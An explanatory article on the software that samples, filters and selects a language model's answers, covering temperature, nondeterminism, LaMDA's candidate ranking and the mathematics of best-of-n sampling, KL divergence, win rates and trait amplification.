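# Software that selects, prompts and filters a language model's answers, and how it changes model behaviour

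## What stands between a language model and its user

A chatbot is a language model with software around it, which engineers call a scaffold or harness. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible continuation. The software adds instructions to what the user typed, draws one or more answers from the model, may throw some away, and shows one to the user. Two products built on the same model can therefore answer the same question quite differently, and a user who sees only the final reply cannot tell how much of it came from the model.

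### From scores to sentences

A model works with tokens, which are pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is fixed and usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The text that the model reads before it writes is its context. From the context the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

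p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number that belongs to the software's settings and not to the network. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-support system whose context reads "refund order please" and whose vocabulary has shrunk to four possible next tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Temperature does this to them:

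| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Every column uses the same four scores. The system denies the request in about one in a thousand draws at the low setting and about eight in a hundred at the high setting.

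To pick a token, the software draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Each token has a stretch of that interval as long as its probability, and the software picks the one whose stretch contains the number. At temperature 1, looking up the order has the stretch from 0 to 0.637, escalation from 0.637 to 0.839, clarification from 0.839 to 0.981, and denial from 0.981 to 1. A draw of 0.9 therefore produces a request for clarification, although that token is only the third most probable. Operators often exclude the least probable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps tokens in descending order of probability until their total reaches at least p. With k = 2, the probabilities in the toy case become 0.759 for looking up the order and 0.241 for escalation, and no draw can produce a denial. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable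 token. In practice, "temperature 0" means greedy decoding, because the temperature formula would divide by zero.

The software then appends the chosen token to the context, runs the network again, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms. Each token's probability is below 1, so a long answer has a tiny probability however good it is. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^94 possible twenty-token continuations.

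### Why the same question gets different answers

Sampling is the most obvious reason the same prompt can get different answers. One different token early on changes the context for everything after it, so a reply that opens with "Yes" continues differently from one that opens with "That depends". Hydari and Iqbal point out that this randomness is reproducible in principle, because the same random numbers, network, context and arithmetic produce the same text. Users of a commercial service control few of these.

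Answers can still vary under greedy decoding, which ought to remove the variation. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

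The cause is the server, which processes many users' requests together in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a different result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Such differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. After Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all thousand answers were identical. The rewritten operations were slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, the faster of two versions took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

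The difference in that example is harmless because both birthplaces are correct. It matters more for models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that minor rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and change a model's measured accuracy. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes evaluation suites that still wrongly treat greedy decoding as reproducible.

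Answers to the same question may also differ because the software gave the model different input, such as a new date, a stored memory or a newly retrieved web page. Providers may also replace the network without changing the product's name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. OpenAI warns developers that outputs can drift over time and supplies an identifier to help them notice changes. A single strange reply is therefore weak evidence about a model. Asking twenty times gives better evidence but doesn't show what the software did each time.

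### The scaffold, and one message's way through it

The terms for this software are not settled. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), "agent scaffold" first meant what developers assemble before the model runs, and "agent harness" came to mean the whole layer around the model, without an agreed definition. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the terms as near-synonyms. The software they describe varies widely in size. One scaffold in that study is 100 lines of Python, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a permission system and its own plugins.

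For explaining a chatbot's behaviour, it is useful to define the scaffold broadly, as all the software between the model and the user. This includes the sampling settings and the rules that decide which model receives which request, both of which *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts as parts of the harness. It excludes training, because a scaffold, as *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) defines it, keeps the underlying model fixed. Under this broad definition, people always use a model through some scaffold. Even a bare prompt and response need code to format the input and display the output, which *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) calls a trivial harness. When researchers query a model "directly" for comparison, they remove the scaffold they are studying but still use this minimal code.

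Suppose a user types "I've just started learning the cello." The scaffold first builds the context, starting with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that the user usually cannot see. It then adds the earlier turns of the conversation, any stored or retrieved material, and finally the new message. The network processes all of this as one sequence of tokens.

The scaffold then samples from the model. The simplest scaffold draws one answer and uses it. Others draw several complete answers, called candidates, each from the same context but with its own random numbers. An output filter, which may be a hand-written rule or a trained classifier, removes candidates that break some policy. If more than one remains, a selector ranks them and takes the top one. Drawing n candidates and returning the one with the highest score is called best-of-n sampling, and the next section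 works out its mathematics exactly. Finally, the scaffold formats the selected answer and displays it, normally without showing the user the other candidates.

Few systems follow exactly this order. A product that shows words as the model produces them cannot compare complete answers first, unless it does so out of sight and then replays the chosen answer. A coding agent repeats the stages many times, running tools in between. The stages are still a reasonable description, and Google once published a working system that had all of them.

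### LaMDA and its forerunner

That system grew out of Meena, a chatbot that Google trained on public social media conversations and described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). Meena used a method called sample-and-rank, in which the software drew 20 candidate replies at a temperature of 0.88 and returned the one to which the network gave the highest probability. People rated whether replies made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation. Changes to the software around the network, namely tuned decoding and a filtering mechanism, raised the average of the two scores from 72% for the basic version to 79% for the full version.

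Google announced LaMDA in May 2021. The following January, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described two versions with different scaffolds. The pretrained version, a network of up to 137 billion parameters trained only to predict the next token, used the same approach as Meena. The software drew 16 candidate answers using top-k sampling (k = 40) and ranked them by a score based on log-likelihood and length.

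Likelihood is a poor guide to a good reply, because the most likely reply is often one that would fit any conversation. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a dummy program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", yet scores 70% on making sense, higher than some large dialogue models.

For the fine-tuned version they therefore replaced likelihood with learned judgements. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and other crowdworkers marked each reply as sensible or not, specific or not, interesting or not. A further 8,000 conversations, some of them deliberate attempts to provoke the system, supplied labels for safety. The team trained LaMDA to predict these ratings. In use, the software dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by

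3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The team chose the weight of 3 because it worked well across their measures, not for a theoretical reason. They report 16 candidates for the pretrained version only. In Google's announcement, a blog post also titled *LaMDA*, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) write of "several" candidates for the fine-tuned version.

Here is the procedure applied to the cello message. The four candidates, their numbers and the safety threshold of 0.80 are invented.

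| Candidate | Chance of this exact text in one draw | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "That's great!" | 1 in 50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| B: "Practise a little every day." | 1 in 900 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.44 |
| C: "Record yourself once a week. You'll hear things your hands don't notice." | 1 in 2 million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 4.15 |
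| D: "Play until your fingers go numb. That's the old secret of a strong left hand." | 1 in 5 million | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 4.31 |

D has the best score, but the safety filter removes it before the ranking. Of the remaining three, C ranks first and A last, even though A is the network's most likely output, 40,000 times more likely than C. B would overtake C only if C's estimated sensibleness fell from 0.90 to about 0.66. The user sees C and might well conclude that the model tends to give thoughtful practical advice, although in this invented case it mostly produces "That's great!"

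In LaMDA, the network that generated candidate replies also rated them for filtering and ranking. To rate a candidate, the software appended the name of a quality, such as "sensible", to the conversation and the reply, then read the probability that the network gave to the desired rating as the next token. This took little extra computation because the network had already processed the rest of the text. "Scaffold" therefore refers to a role in the system, and a trained network can fill part of that role, even if its own output is under review.

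Many later systems use a reward model as the judge. It is trained on people's preference judgements to give each answer a numerical score. Typically, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model is trained to score the preferred answer higher. LaMDA's raters are similar, but they learned from yes-or-no labels on single replies.

The fine-tuned LaMDA had one more stage, which could rewrite the network's draft reply. In an example from Thoppilan and colleagues, one of them asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft included the claim that she had inspired Miró, which is implausible because he was active until the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. The network then produced two search queries, the software ran them, and the final reply dropped Miró and mentioned her practice of Japanese flower arrangement, with a link. The first word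 of each output determined whether the software sent the text to the search tool or to the user. Developers could also adjust the ranking of replies to suit a product. In a music-recommendation demo, the software moved replies with YouTube links up the order.

The published comparison shows that the fine-tuned version outperformed the pretrained one, but not how much of the gain came from selecting among replies. Quality and safety both rose clearly, and the finished system's replies made sense 92.3% of the time. But the generator, the filter and the ranking rule all changed between the two versions. The team had also used the trained judge to clean up the training data, cutting it from 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000, and had retrained the generator on what was left. The pretrained baseline already used some selection too, returning the best of 16 replies by likelihood.

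*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reports that developers now train frontier models with particular harnesses in the loop, and concludes that the harness is "not a neutral wrapper". A model can pick up habits in training that suit one harness and keep them when it is used with another.

### What outsiders can find out about current products

The big chat products of 2026 don't seem to have any documentation as complete as the LaMDA paper. The best-documented parts are the ones developers need, such as programming interfaces, which companies describe in detail. Some companies, including Anthropic, also publish the system prompts of their chat apps, and the source code of several coding agents is public. Researchers can run an open-weight model on their own hardware and control every sampling setting, as in the Feynman experiment.

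Companies with closed products generally do not publish whether their software generated more than one candidate for an ordinary chat reply, what score it used to choose among them, or what thresholds its filters apply. Developers have also lost some controls. In August 2025, those using Claude Opus 4.1 could still set either temperature or top-p, but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. The later Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and the system ignores these settings, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models. Outsiders therefore cannot test how that model behaves at temperature 0.

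## How best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of answers

In best-of-n sampling, the software draws n complete answers independently from the same context, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. Outsiders can work out how this would change a chatbot's answers, even without knowing whether its software drew several candidates, because the effect follows by arithmetic from the model's probabilities and the scores.

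OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* (April 2022) gives "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for the method. Meena's sample-and-rank was best-of-20, with the network's own probability as the score. The score can also come from a reward model, a test suite or anything else that can rank the candidates. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists among the method's advantages that it needs no extra training and works with almost any model. However, generating n answers takes n times as much computation as generating one. The mathematics is the same whether or not the score measures something desirable.

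### The distribution of the selected answer

All the answers a model could give to a question can be arranged along the interval from 0 to 1, from lowest score to highest, each occupying a segment as long as its probability. Drawing one answer from the model is then equivalent to picking a uniform random number from the interval and taking the answer whose segment contains it, just as the software does with tokens.

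Best-of-n picks n such numbers. Scores rise from left to right, so the winner is the answer whose stretch contains the largest number. The largest of n numbers is at most t only if all n of them are, and each is with probability t, so

P(largest ≤ t) = t^n

Suppose a single draw has probability a of scoring below a given answer and probability b of scoring no higher than it. That answer has probability b − a in a single draw and b^n − a^n under best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, assuming that no two answers have the same score. If answers tie, the formula gives the tied group's total probability, and the tie-breaking rule determines how that is divided among them.

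One of their examples has only three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. The formula gives:

| Answer | Stretch | One draw | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 to 0.3 | 30% | 0.8% | under 0.001% |
| Middle | 0.3 to 0.9 | 60% | 64.8% | 18.5% |
| Best | 0.9 to 1 | 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% |

The middle answer is slightly more likely to be selected at n = 4, because it often beats the worst answer, and much less likely at n = 16, because the samples almost always include the best answer.

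Real answers are long, so each exact text is very improbable and can be described by a single quantile U, the share of the model's own answers that score no higher. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile U by about n × U^(n−1). The multiplier is n at the top. At the median, it is 0.5 for n = 4 and about 1/2,000 for n = 16. It equals 1 at U = 0.63 for n = 4 and at U = 0.83 for n = 16, so with sixteen candidates only roughly the top sixth of the model's answers become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

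*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact version of the multiplier that accounts for drawing the same text twice and never exceeds n. The useful cello answer in the earlier invented example had a one in 2 million chance of appearing in a single draw, so its chance of being the answer returned from sixteen draws is at most one in 125,000. Users still see far more answers of that kind, because many different texts share the top quantiles.

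Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score, or taking the logarithm of positive ones, doesn't change the selected answer. LaMDA's weight of 3 for sensibleness mattered because it changed the ranking of replies, but doubling all three weights to 6, 2 and 2 would have produced the same ranking. The formula also covers a filter applied before the ranking if rejected candidates are counted as lowest, except when all n fail. Taking the best of four answers, each already the best of four by the same score, gives the best of sixteen, because (t^4)^4 = t^16.

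### How far the answers move from the model's own

Researchers usually measure the size of this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If p(y) is the probability of answer y in a single draw and q(y) is its probability after selection, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers. For each answer the user might receive, the logarithm records how many times likelier selection has made it, and the formula averages these logarithms over what users actually receive. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For scale, a filter that redraws until an answer falls in some permitted set has a divergence of log(1/w), where w is the model's probability of landing in the set. That is 0.69 nats if half of all answers pass and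 2.30 if a tenth do. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 comes to 0.45 nats.

A small KL divergence limits how much the answers can have changed, since Pinsker's inequality implies that the frequency of any trait can change by at most √(KL/2). Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies the same inequality to the errors of a score. The divergence does not measure whether the answers improved. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes that two selection rules with equal KL can produce different gains.

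For best-of-n, a short formula long passed for the exact value:

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n comes from treating the winner's position t on the interval from 0 to 1 as the answer itself. That position has density n × t^(n−1). The average of log t is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the density is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 nats for n = 16. OpenAI said the formula is exact if the distribution has no point masses, meaning no single outcome has a probability above zero. A language model's distribution consists entirely of point masses. Most of their probabilities are tiny, so the condition seems unimportant, and several later papers used the formula without it.

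Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence and not its value. They show the difference with a model that has two possible answers, each with probability ½, and a score that prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. However large n becomes, the most selection can do is raise the better answer from ½ to 1, a doubling, so the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula grows without limit:

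| n | log n − (n−1)/n | True KL with two equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

The formula overestimates the shift in the distribution because it includes changes in the largest random number that don't affect the answer. For example, if that number rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and both values correspond to the same answer, the user gets the same text.

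The size of the formula's error depends on the question. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For an open-ended request where every exact text has less than one chance in a million, that is under 0.0005 nats at n = 16. For a question with a short answer, the bound is useless. Beirami and colleagues put "What is the capital of France?" to Google's Gemma 9B model and found that the formula was well off even at n of about 20. Because the formula gives too high a value, published comparisons that relied on it overstated how far best-of-n moved from the model.

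Even the overestimate grows slowly with n. OpenAI reported that on tasks such as summarisation, training against a reward model could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach that. A modest n can still help a lot. In WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, although OpenAI notes that the 64 attempts also visited many more websites.

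### How often the selected answer wins

KL divergence measures how far selection moves the distribution of answers from the model's own. The usual measure of the gain from selection is the win rate, the probability that the selected answer outscores one fresh answer from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win.

The best of n candidates outscores a fresh answer with probability n/(n + 1), because all n + 1 answers are drawn from the same distribution and each is equally likely to score highest. This win rate is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64, so most of the gain comes from the first few candidates.

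This too is an upper bound, because the fresh answer may be identical to the selected one. With the two equally likely answers, the win rate is 72% at n = 4 and cannot exceed 75%. In general, as n grows, the win rate approaches 100% minus half the probability of the best answer. If a model already gives its best answer 90% of the time, selection cannot raise the win rate above 55%.

This calculation compares answers using the same score that selected them, so a 94% win rate is evidence only that the software works as designed. If the software gave every possible text a fixed random number as its score, best-of-16 would still win 94% of comparisons by that score, but human readers would on average see no improvement.

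Software can also reach a given win rate by setting a threshold and redrawing until an answer passes it. To match the 80% win rate of best-of-4, the threshold must let through the top 40% of answers. This takes 2.5 draws on average instead of 4, but moves the distribution 0.92 nats instead of 0.64. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n gives the better trade-off between win rate and how far the distribution moves, while redrawing makes better use of a fixed amount of computation.

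### Selection compared with training on the same score

A company that has a reward model can use it to train the network instead of using it to choose among sampled answers. Liu and colleagues give the standard objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(q‖p)

The constant β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The distribution that solves this problem exactly is

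q(y) = p(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward of answer y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Actual training only approximates this solution.

Training and selection both reweight the model's distribution. Training multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward, while best-of-n multiplies it by a power of its rank. To compare such methods, Wahi constructed a case with five possible answers. The table uses the probabilities from that case and one of its two sets of scores. The last column uses β = 0.295, which puts the trained distribution and best-of-4 at the same distance from the model's distribution, 0.57 nats.

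| Answer | Score | Model alone | Best of 4 | Ideal training, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| b | 0.45 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 26.4% |
| c | 0.80 | 16.0% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| d | 0.92 | 3.5% | 13.1% | 15.1% |
| e | 1.00 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The two columns are similar, and their win rates against the model are nearly the same, 77.6% and 77.7%. If the score of answer e rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, best-of-4 still returns e 2.0% of the time, because e was already ranked first. Under ideal training with the same β, e jumps from 2.8% to 96%. Training weights each answer by an exponential of its score, which has no upper limit, while best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. A reward model that greatly overrates one rare answer can therefore do more damage through training than through best-of-n with a small n. Wahi warns against using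 such cases to rank the safety of the two methods in general, since the outcome depends on which answers are scored wrongly. If the overrated answer is common, best-of-n will find it at once.

Sessa and colleagues relate the two methods by replacing the reward with the logarithm of the quantile, log U, and setting β to 1/(n − 1). The training weight becomes exp((n − 1) × log U), which is U^(n−1), the weight that best-of-n applies when repeated answers are negligible. Best-of-n therefore gives the ideal result of training on log U. This reward falls by 0.69 from the top answer to the median and by another 3.9 from the median to the bottom hundredth, so training on it does more to discourage bad answers than to favour excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this makes the method harder to exploit than ordinary reward training.

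Without the change of reward, the two distributions rarely agree exactly. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show that for a single output the distributions coincide only if the distribution of scores rises exponentially to a maximum score and stops there. They also prove that the difference per token shrinks towards zero as outputs get longer, provided the reward is a sum over neighbouring pieces of text and n grows exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer would need about 22,000 candidates, so the theorem offers little guidance when n is only sixteen.

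Whether best-of-n is better than other methods depends partly on how success is measured. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found that best-of-n offers essentially the best possible win rate for a given KL divergence. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, respond to an earlier analysis that judged best-of-n suboptimal by average true reward. They object that this average is "a somewhat artificial construct", because people supply comparisons between answers and never a true numerical reward. They prove that best-of-n is optimal by win rate under the true preferences if the reward model mostly orders pairs of typical answers correctly and the operator tunes n. Tuning is needed because too large an n can favour answers that the reward model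 scores highly but people would not prefer.

Models can also be trained on answers chosen by best-of-n sampling. Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma models to imitate their own best-of-n output, so that a single sample would be as good as the best of many, and Meta used best-of-n answers to train Llama 2. The selector still influences such a model's answers when the model is called directly, without the selection software.

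### Which traits become more common

Users care less about nats than about what the answers are like: how long, how cautious, how flattering. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact rule while studying agreement with users' false beliefs, but it holds for any trait:

change in frequency = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

g is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, so the average of g is the trait's frequency. g can also be a quantity such as length, and the rule then gives the change in its average. U is again the answer's reward quantile, the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. U^(n−1) is the probability that none of the other n − 1 candidates scores higher than this answer. Cov is the covariance of g and U^(n−1) over single answers drawn from the model without selection, which is the average of their product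 minus the product of their averages. It is positive when answers with the trait are more likely than others to be selected. The covariance is multiplied by n because any of the n candidates can be the one selected.

Any of the n candidates can be selected, so the frequency after selection is n times the average of g × U^(n−1). The average of U^(n−1) alone is 1/n, because each candidate is equally likely to be selected. The original frequency, which is the average of g, therefore equals n × (average of g) × (average of U^(n−1)). Subtracting this from the frequency after selection leaves n times the covariance of g and U^(n−1). Like the formula for single answers, this result assumes no ties.

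If a trait appears in 10% of the model's answers and those answers fill the top tenth of scores, then with n = 4 the average of g × U³ is 0.0860, and the product of the averages is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The covariance is 0.0610, and four times that is 0.244, so the trait rises from 10% to 34.4%. A direct calculation gives the same result, because the selected answer lacks the trait only if all four candidates miss the top tenth, and 1 − 0.9^4 is 0.344.

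Suppose instead that the answers with the trait are spread evenly over the top half of scores, where they make up a fifth of the answers. The winner comes from the top half unless all four candidates fall in the bottom half, so it comes from there with probability 93.75%. A fifth of that is 18.75%. If the trait is spread evenly over the bottom half, its new frequency is a fifth of the remaining 6.25%, or 1.25%. The same method gives the other figures:

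| Where the 10% with the trait lie | One draw | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | As n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the top tenth | 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% | towards 100% |
| Spread over the top half | 10% | 18.75% | 20.0% | towards 20% |
| Spread over the whole range | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Spread over the bottom half | 10% | 1.25% | 0.0003% | towards 0% |
| Filling the 65th to 75th percentiles | 10% | 13.8% | 0.9% | towards 0% |

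With four candidates, the second row is most of the way to its limit, while the first is still far from its own. As the number of candidates grows, the selected answers increasingly come from only the highest-scoring ones, so the share of selected answers with a trait approaches the trait's share among those.

The last row shows that results from testing a system at one n may not hold when it is deployed at another. Answers with that trait score clearly above average, and best-of-4 makes them more common, but best-of-16 almost eliminates them. A trait that correlates positively with the score therefore doesn't always become more common. It does so only if it correlates positively with U^(n−1) for the n in use.

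The designers of a score need not have had the trait in mind. If longer answers happen to crowd the top of the ranking, selection makes answers longer, even if the instructions to the raters never mentioned length. The trait does have to vary, however. For a yes-or-no trait with frequency f, the rule can also be written as

change = n × f × (1 − f) × (average U^(n−1) with the trait − average U^(n−1) without it)

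When the model always or never shows the trait, f × (1 − f) is zero and selection does not change how often the trait appears. Shapira and colleagues write that optimisation pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases". They prove a corresponding rule for ideal training, which uses the trait's covariance with exp(r/β), divided by the average of exp(r/β).

The number of candidates limits how much best-of-n sampling can change the frequency of any trait. With four candidates, the largest possible rise is 47 percentage points, from 37% to 84%, which occurs when the answers with the trait are exactly the top-scoring 37%. With sixteen candidates, the largest possible rise is 78 points. Pinsker's inequality with the KL bound gives looser limits of 56 and 96 points.

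These effects apply to each prompt separately. Selection can increase a trait on half of the prompts and decrease it on the other half, leaving the overall average unchanged, so an unchanged average is poor evidence that selection does not affect a behaviour.

A researcher who can see the candidates does not have to run best-of-n separately for every n. OpenAI describes an estimator that reuses one batch. Draw N candidates, rank them from 1 (worst) to N (best), and consider every possible subset of size n. The candidate with rank i wins in a share of them equal to

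C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In a batch of 16, the top candidate wins a quarter of all groups of four, and the twelfth from the bottom wins about 9%. Adding up these shares for the candidates with a trait gives an estimate of its frequency under best-of-4, and the same 16 answers serve for every n up to 16.

### What selection cannot return

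Best-of-n can only return one of the n candidates the model produced. If some kind of answer has probability p in one draw, the chance that at least one candidate is of that kind is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which never exceeds n × p. For a kind that appears once in a thousand draws, sixteen candidates give a chance of 1.6%, and a 50% chance requires 693. Even a perfect selector could not improve these figures or avoid a mistake that every candidate contains.

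Beirami and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example that has five possible answers. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, best-of-n soon selects the second-best answer almost every time, and the KL divergence levels off near 1.4 nats. It stays there until n approaches 10,000 and the best answer begins to appear among the samples.

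Wahi notes, however, that the softmax gives every token some probability, so no finite text is strictly impossible unless the software excludes tokens outright, as top-k sampling did to rule out the denial in the refund example. In practice, whether an answer turns up depends on how rare it is compared with the number of draws. Training can change behaviour more than best-of-n sampling can, because it can make a behaviour that the original model almost never showed common enough to appear in ordinary single draws.

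Scaffolds can get around the limit by doing more than choosing among finished answers. LaMDA's search stage rewrote a draft, so the result could be text that no candidate contained. Blockwise best-of-n draws several continuations of a few tokens each, keeps the best, and repeats from there. The final answer combines the chosen pieces and might never have appeared among n complete draws. Beirami and colleagues report that this method generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL to ordinary best-of-n, with an n ten times smaller.

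## What does the choosing, and how accurate it is

Best-of-n returns a right answer only if at least one candidate is right and the selector picks it. Coverage is the chance that at least one candidate is right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 20% of draws. Ten candidates all miss with probability 0.8^10, about 11%, so coverage is 89%. A selector that always recognised a right answer would return one 89% of the time, while one that picked at random would do so 20% of the time, the same as a single draw.

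### Coverage against the accuracy of the chosen answer

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from open-weight models. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, and how often a selection method picked a correct one. On 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.4% with 10,000. They selected answers by majority vote, by reward model score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

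Dividing chosen accuracy by coverage gives the chance of picking a right answer when one is available. On these figures, this chance fell from 49% to 42% because right answers were very rare for the problems that became solvable late. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such experiments, argues for measuring all three quantities separately.

Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to right answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and judged over 90% of them sound, even on problems the model seldom solved. A better selector could therefore have used the reasoning to recognise right answers even when they were rare. More sampling would not have produced that selector. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that extra samples can keep raising the chance that a useful candidate appears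 without making it any easier to identify. To identify it, the software needs another signal, such as a test, a proof check or a trained reviewer.

The best-known result in *Large Language Monkeys* is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. These figures measure coverage, which counts an issue as fixed if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, but a developer with a new bug rarely has a ready-made test for the fix.

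Coverage also grows more slowly over a whole benchmark than the 20% example suggests. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. Ten candidates give 61% coverage, rather than the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Likelihood and majority votes

The selector that needs the least extra computation is the model's own likelihood, which Meena and the pretrained LaMDA used, because the software already has the token probabilities. Likelihood favours replies that would suit any conversation. It also scores a particular wording, while the user usually cares about the answer that the wording arrives at. A model might reach 42 by a thousand derivations, each improbable, and 41 by a single derivation that is more probable than any one of them. Ranking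 by likelihood then returns 41 if that derivation is among the candidates.

A majority vote avoids this by counting final answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method for language models. The software prompts the model to reason step by step, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Each answer's share of the votes estimates how likely the model is to reach it by any chain of reasoning. The method needs no training, labels or second model, but software must be able to recognise when two answers are the same, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. It is therefore little help with an essay or a piece of advice.

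As the number of candidates grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, even if it is wrong. The table below uses invented figures in which the right answer always has a probability of 20%. In the third column, the wrong answers all differ from one another. In the last column, one wrong answer has a probability of 30% and the rest all differ. The software breaks ties at random.

| Candidates | Coverage | Vote right, errors scattered | Vote right, one common error |
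|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 32% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8% |

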